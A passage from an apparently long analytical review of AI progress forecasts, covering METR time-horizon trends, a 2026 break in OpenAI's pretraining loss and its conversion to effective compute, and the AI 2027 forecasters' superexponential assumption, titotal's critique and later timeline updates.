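| A lasting change to 1.9 times the old pace | 28.5 | 28.5 |
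| A jump of 4 points and a lasting change to 1.63 times | 28.5 | 24.5 |
| A temporary speed-up that ends | 28.5 | 15 |
| Another 1.9-fold speed-up | 28.5 | 54 |

Suppose Anthropic scores eight new models during that year, each with a standard error of 2 points. The new slope would then have a standard error of about 2.4 points a year. That is precise enough to recognise a return to the old pace or another near-doubling, but not to distinguish 28.5 points a year from 24.5, so the dispute over the size of the jump at Mythos could continue.

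Even a clear result of 28.5 wouldn't show why the pace had changed. Comparing companies would help more. If nostalgebraist is right, other developers should each show one speed-up when they expand reinforcement learning, and OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't show another from the same cause. If the cause is AI's help with research, OpenAI should have sped up again in 2026 as its own tools improved. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that it hasn't clearly done so. OpenAI's researchers used coding tools about ten times as much in November as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. That counts somewhat against METR's explanation, although experiments can get better without becoming more numerous.

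A second break at the same company would be stronger evidence of continuing acceleration. If the pace doubles every 18 months, growth is superexponential but stays finite on every date, like a double exponential. But if the pace doubles each time capability, measured by the logarithm of the time horizon, rises by a fixed amount, the stages get shorter. The first might take 18 months, the next 9 and then 4.5, so infinitely many stages would fit into three years. Two breaks give only one interval, so it would take at least a third to show whether the intervals were getting shorter.

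## Pretraining loss and the growth of effective compute

OpenAI's pretraining loss has a sharp break in 2026, although its capability scores have no clear one. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published the loss series in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a first step towards safety limits that AI companies would share. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. On that view, progress in prediction matters most.

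The series is in log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or a piece of one). A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 to 47%. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to 杨, Pachocki links a log-perplexity below 0.8 to major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and one of about 0.76 to models that solve long-standing open problems.

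Cotra and Denain fit two lines to the loss, which falls by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model. At least five of the 13 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2) came out before February 2026, so the second line depends on at most eight models over about nine months.

If six models after the break typically missed the line by 0.02, the later slope would have a standard error of about 0.04. The loss would clearly be falling faster, but the new pace could be from 0.08 to 0.23 a year. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR now gives a range of four to ten times the old pace, depending on how the analyst fits the trend.

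The earlier slope is also an average over an uneven record. The first line falls by about 0.07 over the roughly three years before the break. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone and then changed little until GPT-5.2, so the break separates a long plateau from a steep fall.

### From loss to effective compute

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. A common form is

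L = E + A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is effective compute, and A and α are constants that describe how much extra compute helps. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. Some of any text is unpredictable. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum", and often nothing earlier in the file settles which.

More compute reduces only L − E, the part of the loss above the floor E. If α is 0.15, halving that part takes about 100 times as much compute.

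Suppose effective compute grows exponentially at a rate r. Then

L − E = (L₀ − E)·e^(−αrt),

where L₀ is the loss at the start. The gap to the floor shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. With a starting loss of 0.88, a floor of 0.3 and compute growing tenfold a year, the loss would fall by 0.17 in the first year, 0.12 in the second and 0.08 in the third. Under a scaling law, steady exponential growth makes a loss curve flatten. OpenAI's became steeper.

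Solving the formula for C and differentiating gives the growth rate of effective compute when the loss is falling by v a year:

g = v/(α(L − E)).

L, E and α are the same just before and just after the break, so g jumps by the same factor as v. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss therefore means a sevenfold change in the growth rate of effective compute, whatever the floor is. The conversion does affect the shape of the curve after the break.

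### How the floor sets the date

If the loss keeps falling in a straight line, it reaches the floor on some date t₀. Until then L − E = v(t₀ − t), and putting this into the scaling law gives

C = (A/v)^(1/α)·(t₀ − t)^(−1/α).

This is a hyperbola with q = 1/α and a singularity at t₀. The trend is a straight line when measured in loss, but it goes to infinity when converted to effective compute. Infinite effective compute here means only that the model predicts everything in OpenAI's code that can be predicted.

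The date depends on E, which nobody knows. 杨 lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, along with its consequence that tiny reductions in loss near the floor could produce very large gains in intelligence.

The table shows the effect of two possible floors, assuming that α is 0.15 and that the loss was 0.88 at the break. Under these assumptions, the loss is about 0.76 in November 2026. Both floors are below the lowest losses Pachocki discusses.

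| | Floor of 0.3 | Floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in effective compute just before the break | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Annual growth just after the break | 6 times | 41 times |
| Annual growth by November 2026 | 9 times | 590 times |
| Total growth, February to November 2026 | 4.5 times | 37 times |
| Growth needed to stay on the line until November 2027 | 15 times | about a billion times |
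| Singularity date | late 2029 | late 2027 |

Both columns are based on the same measured losses. In the first, OpenAI's progress in 2026 was fast but not extraordinary, since frontier training compute alone used to grow more than fourfold a year. In the second, the loss can't follow its linear trend for another year, because no company could increase effective compute a billionfold in that time. Even if the loss floor were zero, the trend would have to end by late 2031, because a loss can't be negative.

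Knowing how fast effective compute is growing wouldn't determine the singularity date either. The growth rate depends on α(L − E), so a high floor E with a large α can imply the same rate as a low floor with a small α. At the break, a floor of 0.6 with α at 0.15 and a floor of 0.3 with α at 0.072 both imply growth of 41 times a year, but their singularity dates are two years apart. OpenAI could try to distinguish the two laws by training one recipe at many scales, but after a tenfold increase in compute their predicted losses, 0.798 and 0.791, differ by only 0.007.

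The data don't show that the loss fell in a straight line. Suppose effective compute began growing exponentially at a faster, constant rate in February. The loss would then fall along a curve that slowly flattens. If this curve and the line agreed in February and November, the largest gap between them would be about 0.003 with the lower floor and 0.008 with the higher one. Differences between individual models could easily hide gaps that small. A one-off increase in the growth rate therefore fits OpenAI's series about as well as a hyperbola does.

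Another year of data would make the fits easier to tell apart. By November 2027 the straight line would reach 0.61, while the flattening curve would be at 0.64 with the lower floor and 0.68 with the higher one. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast of further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The straight line enters that range in April 2027. On the flattening curve, reaching the middle of the range from November's level would take about three times as much effective compute with the lower floor and about 50 times as much with the higher one.

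### Why the loss fell faster

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, thinks that OpenAI was catching up. On this account the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then came a model code-named Spud, around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use computing capacity that it had built up but not yet put into pretraining, in several larger runs that may have overlapped. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so the schedule is feasible.

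gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out. The levels of the loss support gw. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76. With α at 0.15, effective compute grew by about 1.7 times a year over the whole period if the floor is 0.3, and by just over three times if it is 0.6. Both rates are below the earlier growth of frontier training compute, even before any gains in efficiency. By this measure OpenAI's base models ended 2026 no further ahead than steady progress from GPT-4 would have taken them.

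That argument is weaker if α is much smaller. At α = 0.05, the first rate is between four and five times a year and the second is more than 30 times a year, which would be hard to describe as catching up.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, has a similar loss to GPT-5.5 and was larger than OpenAI's other models at the time. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached by building a bigger model.

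Larger training runs alone might be enough, depending on the floor. A company with spare computing capacity could plausibly increase its largest run by a factor of 4.5 in nine months, but a factor of 37 would be much harder to reach without better methods as well.

Patel and Han suggest why better methods and larger runs might arrive together. They think work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, since training runs tend to break down in new ways as they grow. A team that fixed such a problem could make all the delayed increases in compute at once. The loss would drop abruptly, then return to a slower decline once the team had caught up.

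A second explanation is that AI is speeding up the research. According to 杨, Pachocki says that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms and that an avalanche of basic advances could come as early as 2027. Patel and Han relay an argument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI could help with data in particular, because many past improvements in training data look like ones that automated researchers could find by training a model on each version of the data and comparing the results.

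Evidence from Anthropic makes this explanation more credible but doesn't test it on pretraining loss. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubled pace there, without faster growth in training compute, is evidence against the most extreme version of the view that compute limits research. In that version, extra research labour barely helps. Davidson adds that the doubling doesn't test more moderate versions, in which a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

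Help from AI probably doesn't explain most of OpenAI's break. METR credits AI with most of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is far less than a factor of seven. Also, if Spud took three or four months to train, OpenAI had settled on its main methods by about the end of 2025, when its AI tools were weaker. AI could have contributed more to later models. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, whereas growing help from AI could keep the loss on its trend line or push it below.

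The third possibility is that the measurement changed. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o. If the new one split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the same uncertainty would be spread over fewer tokens, and a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide some of the progress between 2023 and 2025 and could roughly halve the ratio of 7.1.

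However, it wouldn't produce the fall in 2026. A tokenizer could do that only if OpenAI had switched again around February to one that produced about 16% more tokens from the same code.

Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible, and reports that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Testing on code is a related worry, because recent models train more heavily on code and may have improved at predicting it faster than at predicting other text. Patel and Han avoided this problem in their own experiments by comparing models on benchmark results, on the grounds that loss on a fixed sample isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

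Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the worry about code on 19 open-weight reasoning models. The paper measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and using one instead of another hardly changed the analysis. This is reassuring about code in general, but the correlations between individual data sets were sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's series uses only one data set, taken from its own codebase.

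The abilities that Pachocki describes also make it unlikely that the break is purely an artefact. Models with a loss below 0.8 did new things in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a change in how the loss was measured wouldn't cause that. An artefact could still have exaggerated the break.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in ECI

A second company's data can help show whether the cause is industry-wide or specific to OpenAI. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less distinct than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

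We would expect this if gw's account is right, because a company that never stopped improving its pretraining has no backlog to release, so its curve should bend less. Anthropic's milder acceleration still needs an explanation, and AI's help with research may be one. Because Anthropic's curve also accelerates, an error confined to OpenAI's data is less likely to be the full explanation.

The levels of the two curves can't be compared, because the companies use different data and, as Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Ivanov made a correction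 of this kind for the public models.

In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed a reason why ECI and METR's second index, MCI, don't share the break in OpenAI's loss. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so progress in using output tokens can raise the scores while the loss stays flat. The balance between the two abilities has also varied over time among OpenAI's models. METR labels such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

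The first half of this hypothesis has good support. Techkoll quotes Kaplan as observing that large-scale reinforcement learning raised ECI a lot but barely changed loss. Similarly, among Ivanov's models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points for each later year of release (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the rate at which ECI rose for the best open-weight models, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss.

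The second half requires a coincidence. Suppose OpenAI's ECI scores rose by 15 points a year before 2026, with one point from lower loss and 14 from better use of output tokens. If the first contribution grew sevenfold, the total would rise to 21 points a year unless the second fell to 8 at about the same time. That could happen if researchers moved from reinforcement learning to pretraining, or if the gains from reinforcement learning were running out. The second contribution might also fall by less without the faster growth being noticed. Even if it stayed at 14, the extra growth over nine months would be only 4.5 points, which might not be visible in a few noisy scores.

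An artefact in the loss data would also leave ECI and MCI without a break, so the mismatch alone can't confirm METR's hypothesis. A test that made models answer without written reasoning would be more informative. If base models really improved much faster after February 2026, the scores of OpenAI's models on such a test should have a break at about the same date.

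## The AI 2027 assumption that each doubling takes less time

AI 2027 is a scenario in which a fictional company automates coding in March 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. The forecast published with it gives a large share of its probability to superexponential growth in time horizons. It models this growth by assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which implies a singularity less than four years after the forecast's starting date. The 10% figure was a judgement, since no data available in 2025 could have determined it.

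### The April 2025 method

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

The forecasters' simpler method extends METR's trend. They start from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculate how long the doublings in between will take. They then add time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract the lead that a company's internal models have over its public ones. The table gives each forecaster's middle estimates, with 80% ranges in brackets. Horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

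| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that it is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that it is slower than exponential | 10% | 10% |
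| Extra time for speed and cost | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The doubling time is a compromise between the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it found from 2024 onwards. The slower-than-exponential runs reverse the 10% rule, so each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

The two forecasters disagree most about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought it would have to handle real projects that take the best people six months. Lifland raised this to ten years on METR's suite because its tasks come with clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were unfamiliar with the code. Jurkovic pointed out that those people had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform engineers well before it reached ten years.

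The next table gives the number of months from April 2025 to each threshold, based on the middle estimates. These figures leave out the last two adjustments and any help from AI.

| Growth | To 1.5 months (about 250 hours) | To 10 years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 71 | 168 |
| Exponential | 45 | 73 |
| Superexponential | 29 | 37 |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. Reaching the higher threshold takes 28 months longer with exponential growth, but only eight months longer with the 10% rule. Under that rule, the forecast date therefore depends much less on the time horizon a superhuman coder requires.

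AI also speeds up research in the simulation. The model measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, so one calendar month can contain several months of progress. Lifland's middle estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast. In the model, half of all progress comes from computing power, which AI does not speed up, so overall progress would be (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75 times as fast. As research speeds up, doublings take less calendar time even in the runs labelled exponential.

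Across thousands of runs with different inputs, Lifland's median for this method was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Lifland preferred a second method, which used time horizons only up to about a month and added separate estimates for other obstacles, such as large codebases. Lifland's median for it was December 2028. After allowing for factors outside both methods, Lifland arrived at an overall median of 2030 and Jurkovic at 2028.

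### How shrinking doublings produce a hyperbola

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and δ the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The first n doublings take

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − δ) + … + T₀(1 − δ)^(n−1) = (T₀/δ)·(1 − (1 − δ)^n).

As n grows, (1 − δ)^n shrinks towards zero. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a time of T₀/δ. Rearranging gives

(1 − δ)^n = 1 − δt/T₀.

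Solving this for n and putting the result into h = h₀·2^n, where h₀ is the starting horizon, gives

h = h₀·(1 − δt/T₀)^(−q), with q = ln 2/(−ln(1 − δ)).

This curve is the hyperbola C/(t_s − t)^q, with its singularity at t_s = T₀/δ. For δ = 0.1, q is about 6.6. If the first doubling takes four months, the singularity comes after 40 months. AI 2027 uses 4.5 months, which puts the singularity after 45 months, in January 2029.

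The table shows the effect of δ when the first doubling takes four months.

| δ | q | Months until the singularity | Months from 15 minutes to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | – | never | 65 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 80 | 45 |
| 8% | 8.3 | 50 | 37 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 40 | 33 |
| 15% | 4.3 | 27 | 25 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 20 | 19 |

The earlier example of 12 models over two years had almost the same curve, with q at 6.2. The standard error of its curvature corresponds to about 14 percentage points in δ. An analyst who estimated δ at 10% from such data could not rule out 30%, or a negative value, which would mean doublings were taking longer over time.

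### titotal's critique and the forecasters' reply

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model and its code. It argues that neither data nor theory supports the superexponential curve. The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and answered the criticisms in December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

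The singularity comes at T₀/δ whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a nanosecond. titotal reports that a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI must have a much longer doubling time. This is a good answer. Under the 10% rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

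If the rule also held in the past, the doublings going back from 15 minutes would have taken 5.0, 5.6, 6.2 and 6.9 months. Those figures are plausible given METR's long-run average of about seven months, but so is a single drop from seven months to 4.5.

When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, the superexponential curve missed METR's earlier points badly. In the model, research in 2022 also ran at about 0.6 times its normal speed. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

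The cause was a bug in how the code raised the research multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 as AI progressed. The code increased the multiplier in equal ratios, so it was 3.1 at the halfway point and fell below 1 for past dates. Lifland had meant to apply the equal ratios to the multiplier minus one, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5. That makes the multiplier 1.9 at the halfway point, and it never falls below 1.

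Correcting this moved the median nine months later. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted the old data much better, and the exponential curve fitted the earliest points worse. The forecasters hadn't checked the fit before publishing, so they attributed the good fit largely to luck. They don't treat it as strong evidence for the superexponential curve.

The original forecast based the 10% figure on METR's recent speed-up, which could have been a one-time change in the trend, and on an intuition that doublings get easier as tasks get longer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes a little under two-thirds as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal doubts that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks.

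AI 2027 also supported this assumption by arguing that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this counts against the assumption, because shorter delays make recent progress look faster than it was. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

The AI 2027 forecasters conceded that their thinking had been underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main reason was that a sufficiently general AI would have an infinite time horizon. They agreed with titotal that the recent speed-up in METR's data is weak evidence for superexponential growth.

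Lifland then estimated δ by judging how hard different doublings would be, without first working out what the answers implied. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a δ of about 7%. Comparing the one-week step with the step from one year to four years gave about 30%. If the first doubling takes four months, a constant δ of 7% leads to a singularity after 57 months, and a constant δ of 30% leads to one after 13 months. The forecasters chose a median of 8% for their next model, partly because 30% fits the past poorly. They were open about relying on intuition, but intuition does little to constrain δ, since the two comparisons gave such different values.

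Every superexponential run in the April model set δ to exactly 10%. titotal considered this one of the most influential settings and objected that it had no range. Lifland added one in May 2025, which moved the median by only a month. High and low values of δ largely cancel in the median, but they spread the individual dates widely, as the table above shows.

AI 2027's website showed a curve through METR's data. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier. titotal noticed that the model used 10% and that no version of the model had produced the curve. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only a rough illustration.

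The forecasters later found that their code had applied the 15% reduction to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon. Under their formula, that logarithm grows as e^(0.395·t^1.15), which is finite for every t. The most widely shared picture of AI 2027's superexponential growth therefore had no singularity, although the rule in its caption leads to one.

The error also affected how people judged the forecast, because in 2025 the published curve was well above the model's typical runs. A commenter on tdo's post compared GPT-5's 25 minutes with four hours, a figure that probably came from this graph. With the middle estimates and no help from AI, the 10% rule gives about 29 minutes for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives the same figure, because the two curves had not yet separated. GPT-5's result was therefore not evidence against the model or for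 its curvature.

titotal fitted the shrinking-doubling formula to METR's data and got a first doubling time of 4.6 months and a δ of 8.4%. A different superexponential curve with three parameters fitted about equally well. The first curve reaches infinity by 2030, while the second gives a horizon of a few months at that point. titotal also drew six curves that a forecaster could defend by ignoring some of the data. Five of them reach Jurkovic's threshold between mid-2026 and 2031, and the sixth never reaches it.

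The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique. Two of the six curves have since been wrong, including the original AI 2027 superexponential curve with Jurkovic's inputs. On both, the 80% horizon passed 250 hours in mid-2026, but even the actual 50% horizons in November 2026 were only about 40 hours.

Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The bug that titotal found accounts for nine months of that 27-month shift. Most of the rest came from the May 2025 update, which Lifland credits to suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest change in that update, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added 13 months.

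Another change, which shifted the forecast by five months, made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. Only a quarter of simulation runs now started out superexponential, but by titotal's count about 90% eventually became superexponential. titotal objected that recent data can't support an upward bend in the trend that hasn't started yet. The forecasters replied that their reasons for expecting the bend are stronger at long horizons. Their reply is coherent, but it places the bend at horizons where METR has no tasks that could detect it.

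### Horizons that depend on effective compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both earlier methods. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. Horizons in this model depend on effective compute instead of the date. Each doubling of the horizon usually takes a slightly smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the one before.

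Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and the next doubling takes four months, or a third of a tenfold increase. With δ at 8%, the horizon becomes infinite after 0.33 ÷ 0.08, or 4.2, tenfold increases. That takes 4.2 years at the current pace, 8.3 years if growth in effective compute halves, and 2.1 years if AI's help doubles that growth. Unlike a curve in calendar time, the model can therefore represent a shortage of chips or faster research. But it still needs a value for δ, and METR's staff noted that there is little data on δ, even though it can move the result by more than two decades.

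The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project says much of the difference comes from its lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward its forecasts for the Automated Coder. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The update lowered its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and cut the required horizon from three years to one.

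By a rough calculation, once a forecaster assumes a singularity, the pace of the next doubling matters far more than the target horizon. If the starting point is Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and δ is 8%, a three-year horizon is 44 months away when the first doubling takes 5.5 months and 32 months away when it takes four. Lowering the target to one year brings the date forward by only another two or three months.

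### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their other reason was that people disagree strongly about whether horizons grow superexponentially with effective compute, and the predictions differ enormously as a result.

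Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

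Shrinking doubling times matter less in this calculation than in the April 2025 forecast because the target is much closer. If each doubling of (uplift − 1) took 10% less time than the last, the time to reach the target would fall from 21 months to 18. In the April 2025 forecast, the same assumption cut the time to Lifland's threshold from 73 months to 37.

But the new inputs are also hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's staff surveys, average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months to correct for the jump at Mythos. Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of deference to other researchers.

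The table shows the months from August 2026 to an uplift of 20.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |

These dates run from May 2027 to May 2029, without any disagreement about the shape of the curve.

The full model still has a bend, which now comes from an assumption about automation. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises along an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%. Lifland and colleagues explain that with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important tasks.

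A simplified case shows how much the ceiling can matter. Suppose AI does a share f of coding instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, so uplift is 1/(1 − f). If f follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of exactly 1, uplift minus one grows exponentially forever. If the ceiling is 1.05, f reaches 1 in finite time and uplift becomes infinite. With that higher ceiling, if uplift starts at 2 and uplift minus one is initially growing at a rate that would double it every five months, uplift passes 20 after 18 months and becomes infinite after 23. The full model's numbers differ because AI agents aren't instant. But today's data, with f at about half, can't distinguish a ceiling of 1 from one of 1.05.

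The other new anchor is the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. The model extends this relationship to the revenue level that the forecasters think would correspond to an Automated Coder. Company accounts measure revenue much more reliably than surveys measure uplift. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, and the accounts don't establish how much revenue full automation of coding would bring.

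Kokotajlo's three forecasts, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. Kokotajlo set them without calculating the results first, but the update acknowledges that existing views could have influenced the choices.

The new anchors greatly reduce the effect of curvature on the Automated Coder forecast, which now depends more on survey answers and guesses about thresholds. Forecasts for anything beyond that milestone still depend on how quickly growth accelerates.

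### The November 2026 update

Three months later the forecasters shortened their timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their biggest reason was METR's review of Anthropic, from which they estimated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That estimate fits METR's figures. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

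This was unlikely under their own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The update therefore also uses several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
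| Extend the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's help exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A straight line is enough to give a date in 2027, so this forecast no longer depends on each doubling taking less time, only on the estimate of the recent pace being right and that pace continuing. The AI Futures Model, which adds further acceleration, gives the earliest date, but that date depends on runs that had a very low probability under the model. If the model was wrong for some reason other than its parameter values, those runs may predict the following year poorly. The date also moves later if the forecasters also require the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

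The 1.7 is uncertain too. If AI caused 80% of the increase at both ends of METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, AI's contribution would range from 1.08 to 2.5, and the low end would hardly justify a new forecast. The 80% was also a guess. A choice of measurement scale and a judgement about causes now determine much of what δ determined in 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before becoming more doubtful about what people inferred from them. Tadepalli thinks a likely cause of the speed-up is more compute for experiments, rather than for training. Tadepalli also argues that faster AI research does not show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because that progress might depend on data that researchers can only collect slowly. This second objection does not affect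 the forecast for AI research, but it weakens the case for the update's 35 to 65% chance of expert-level AI in every field before 2028.

### How progress compares with the scenario

The forecasters have also compared events with AI 2027's predictions. If a measure takes 16 months to make the progress that the scenario predicted for 12 months, its pace is 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 65% in February and raised it to about 75% in July. The result depends on how they combine the measures. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of roughly 70 to 90%.

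The comparison tests the near-term predictions, which the forecasters published with specific numbers. Progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than the forecasters' own medians implied. In April 2025 Kokotajlo expected a superhuman coder in 2028 and Lifland in 2030, while the scenario had one in March 2027. AI's speed-up of research was far behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

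The pace figure does not test whether each doubling takes less time than the last. If horizons followed the 10% rule at 75% speed, they would grow 7.7-fold between April 2025 and August 2026. An exponential with a doubling time of 5.4 months would give the same growth, and the two curves would differ by only 8% halfway through the period. Only the slowed-down 10% curve, a hyperbola, would later become infinite, in April 2030.

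Projecting the scenario forward at a fixed percentage of its pace also assumes its later acceleration, which nobody has yet been able to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Those dates depend on events otherwise following the scenario.

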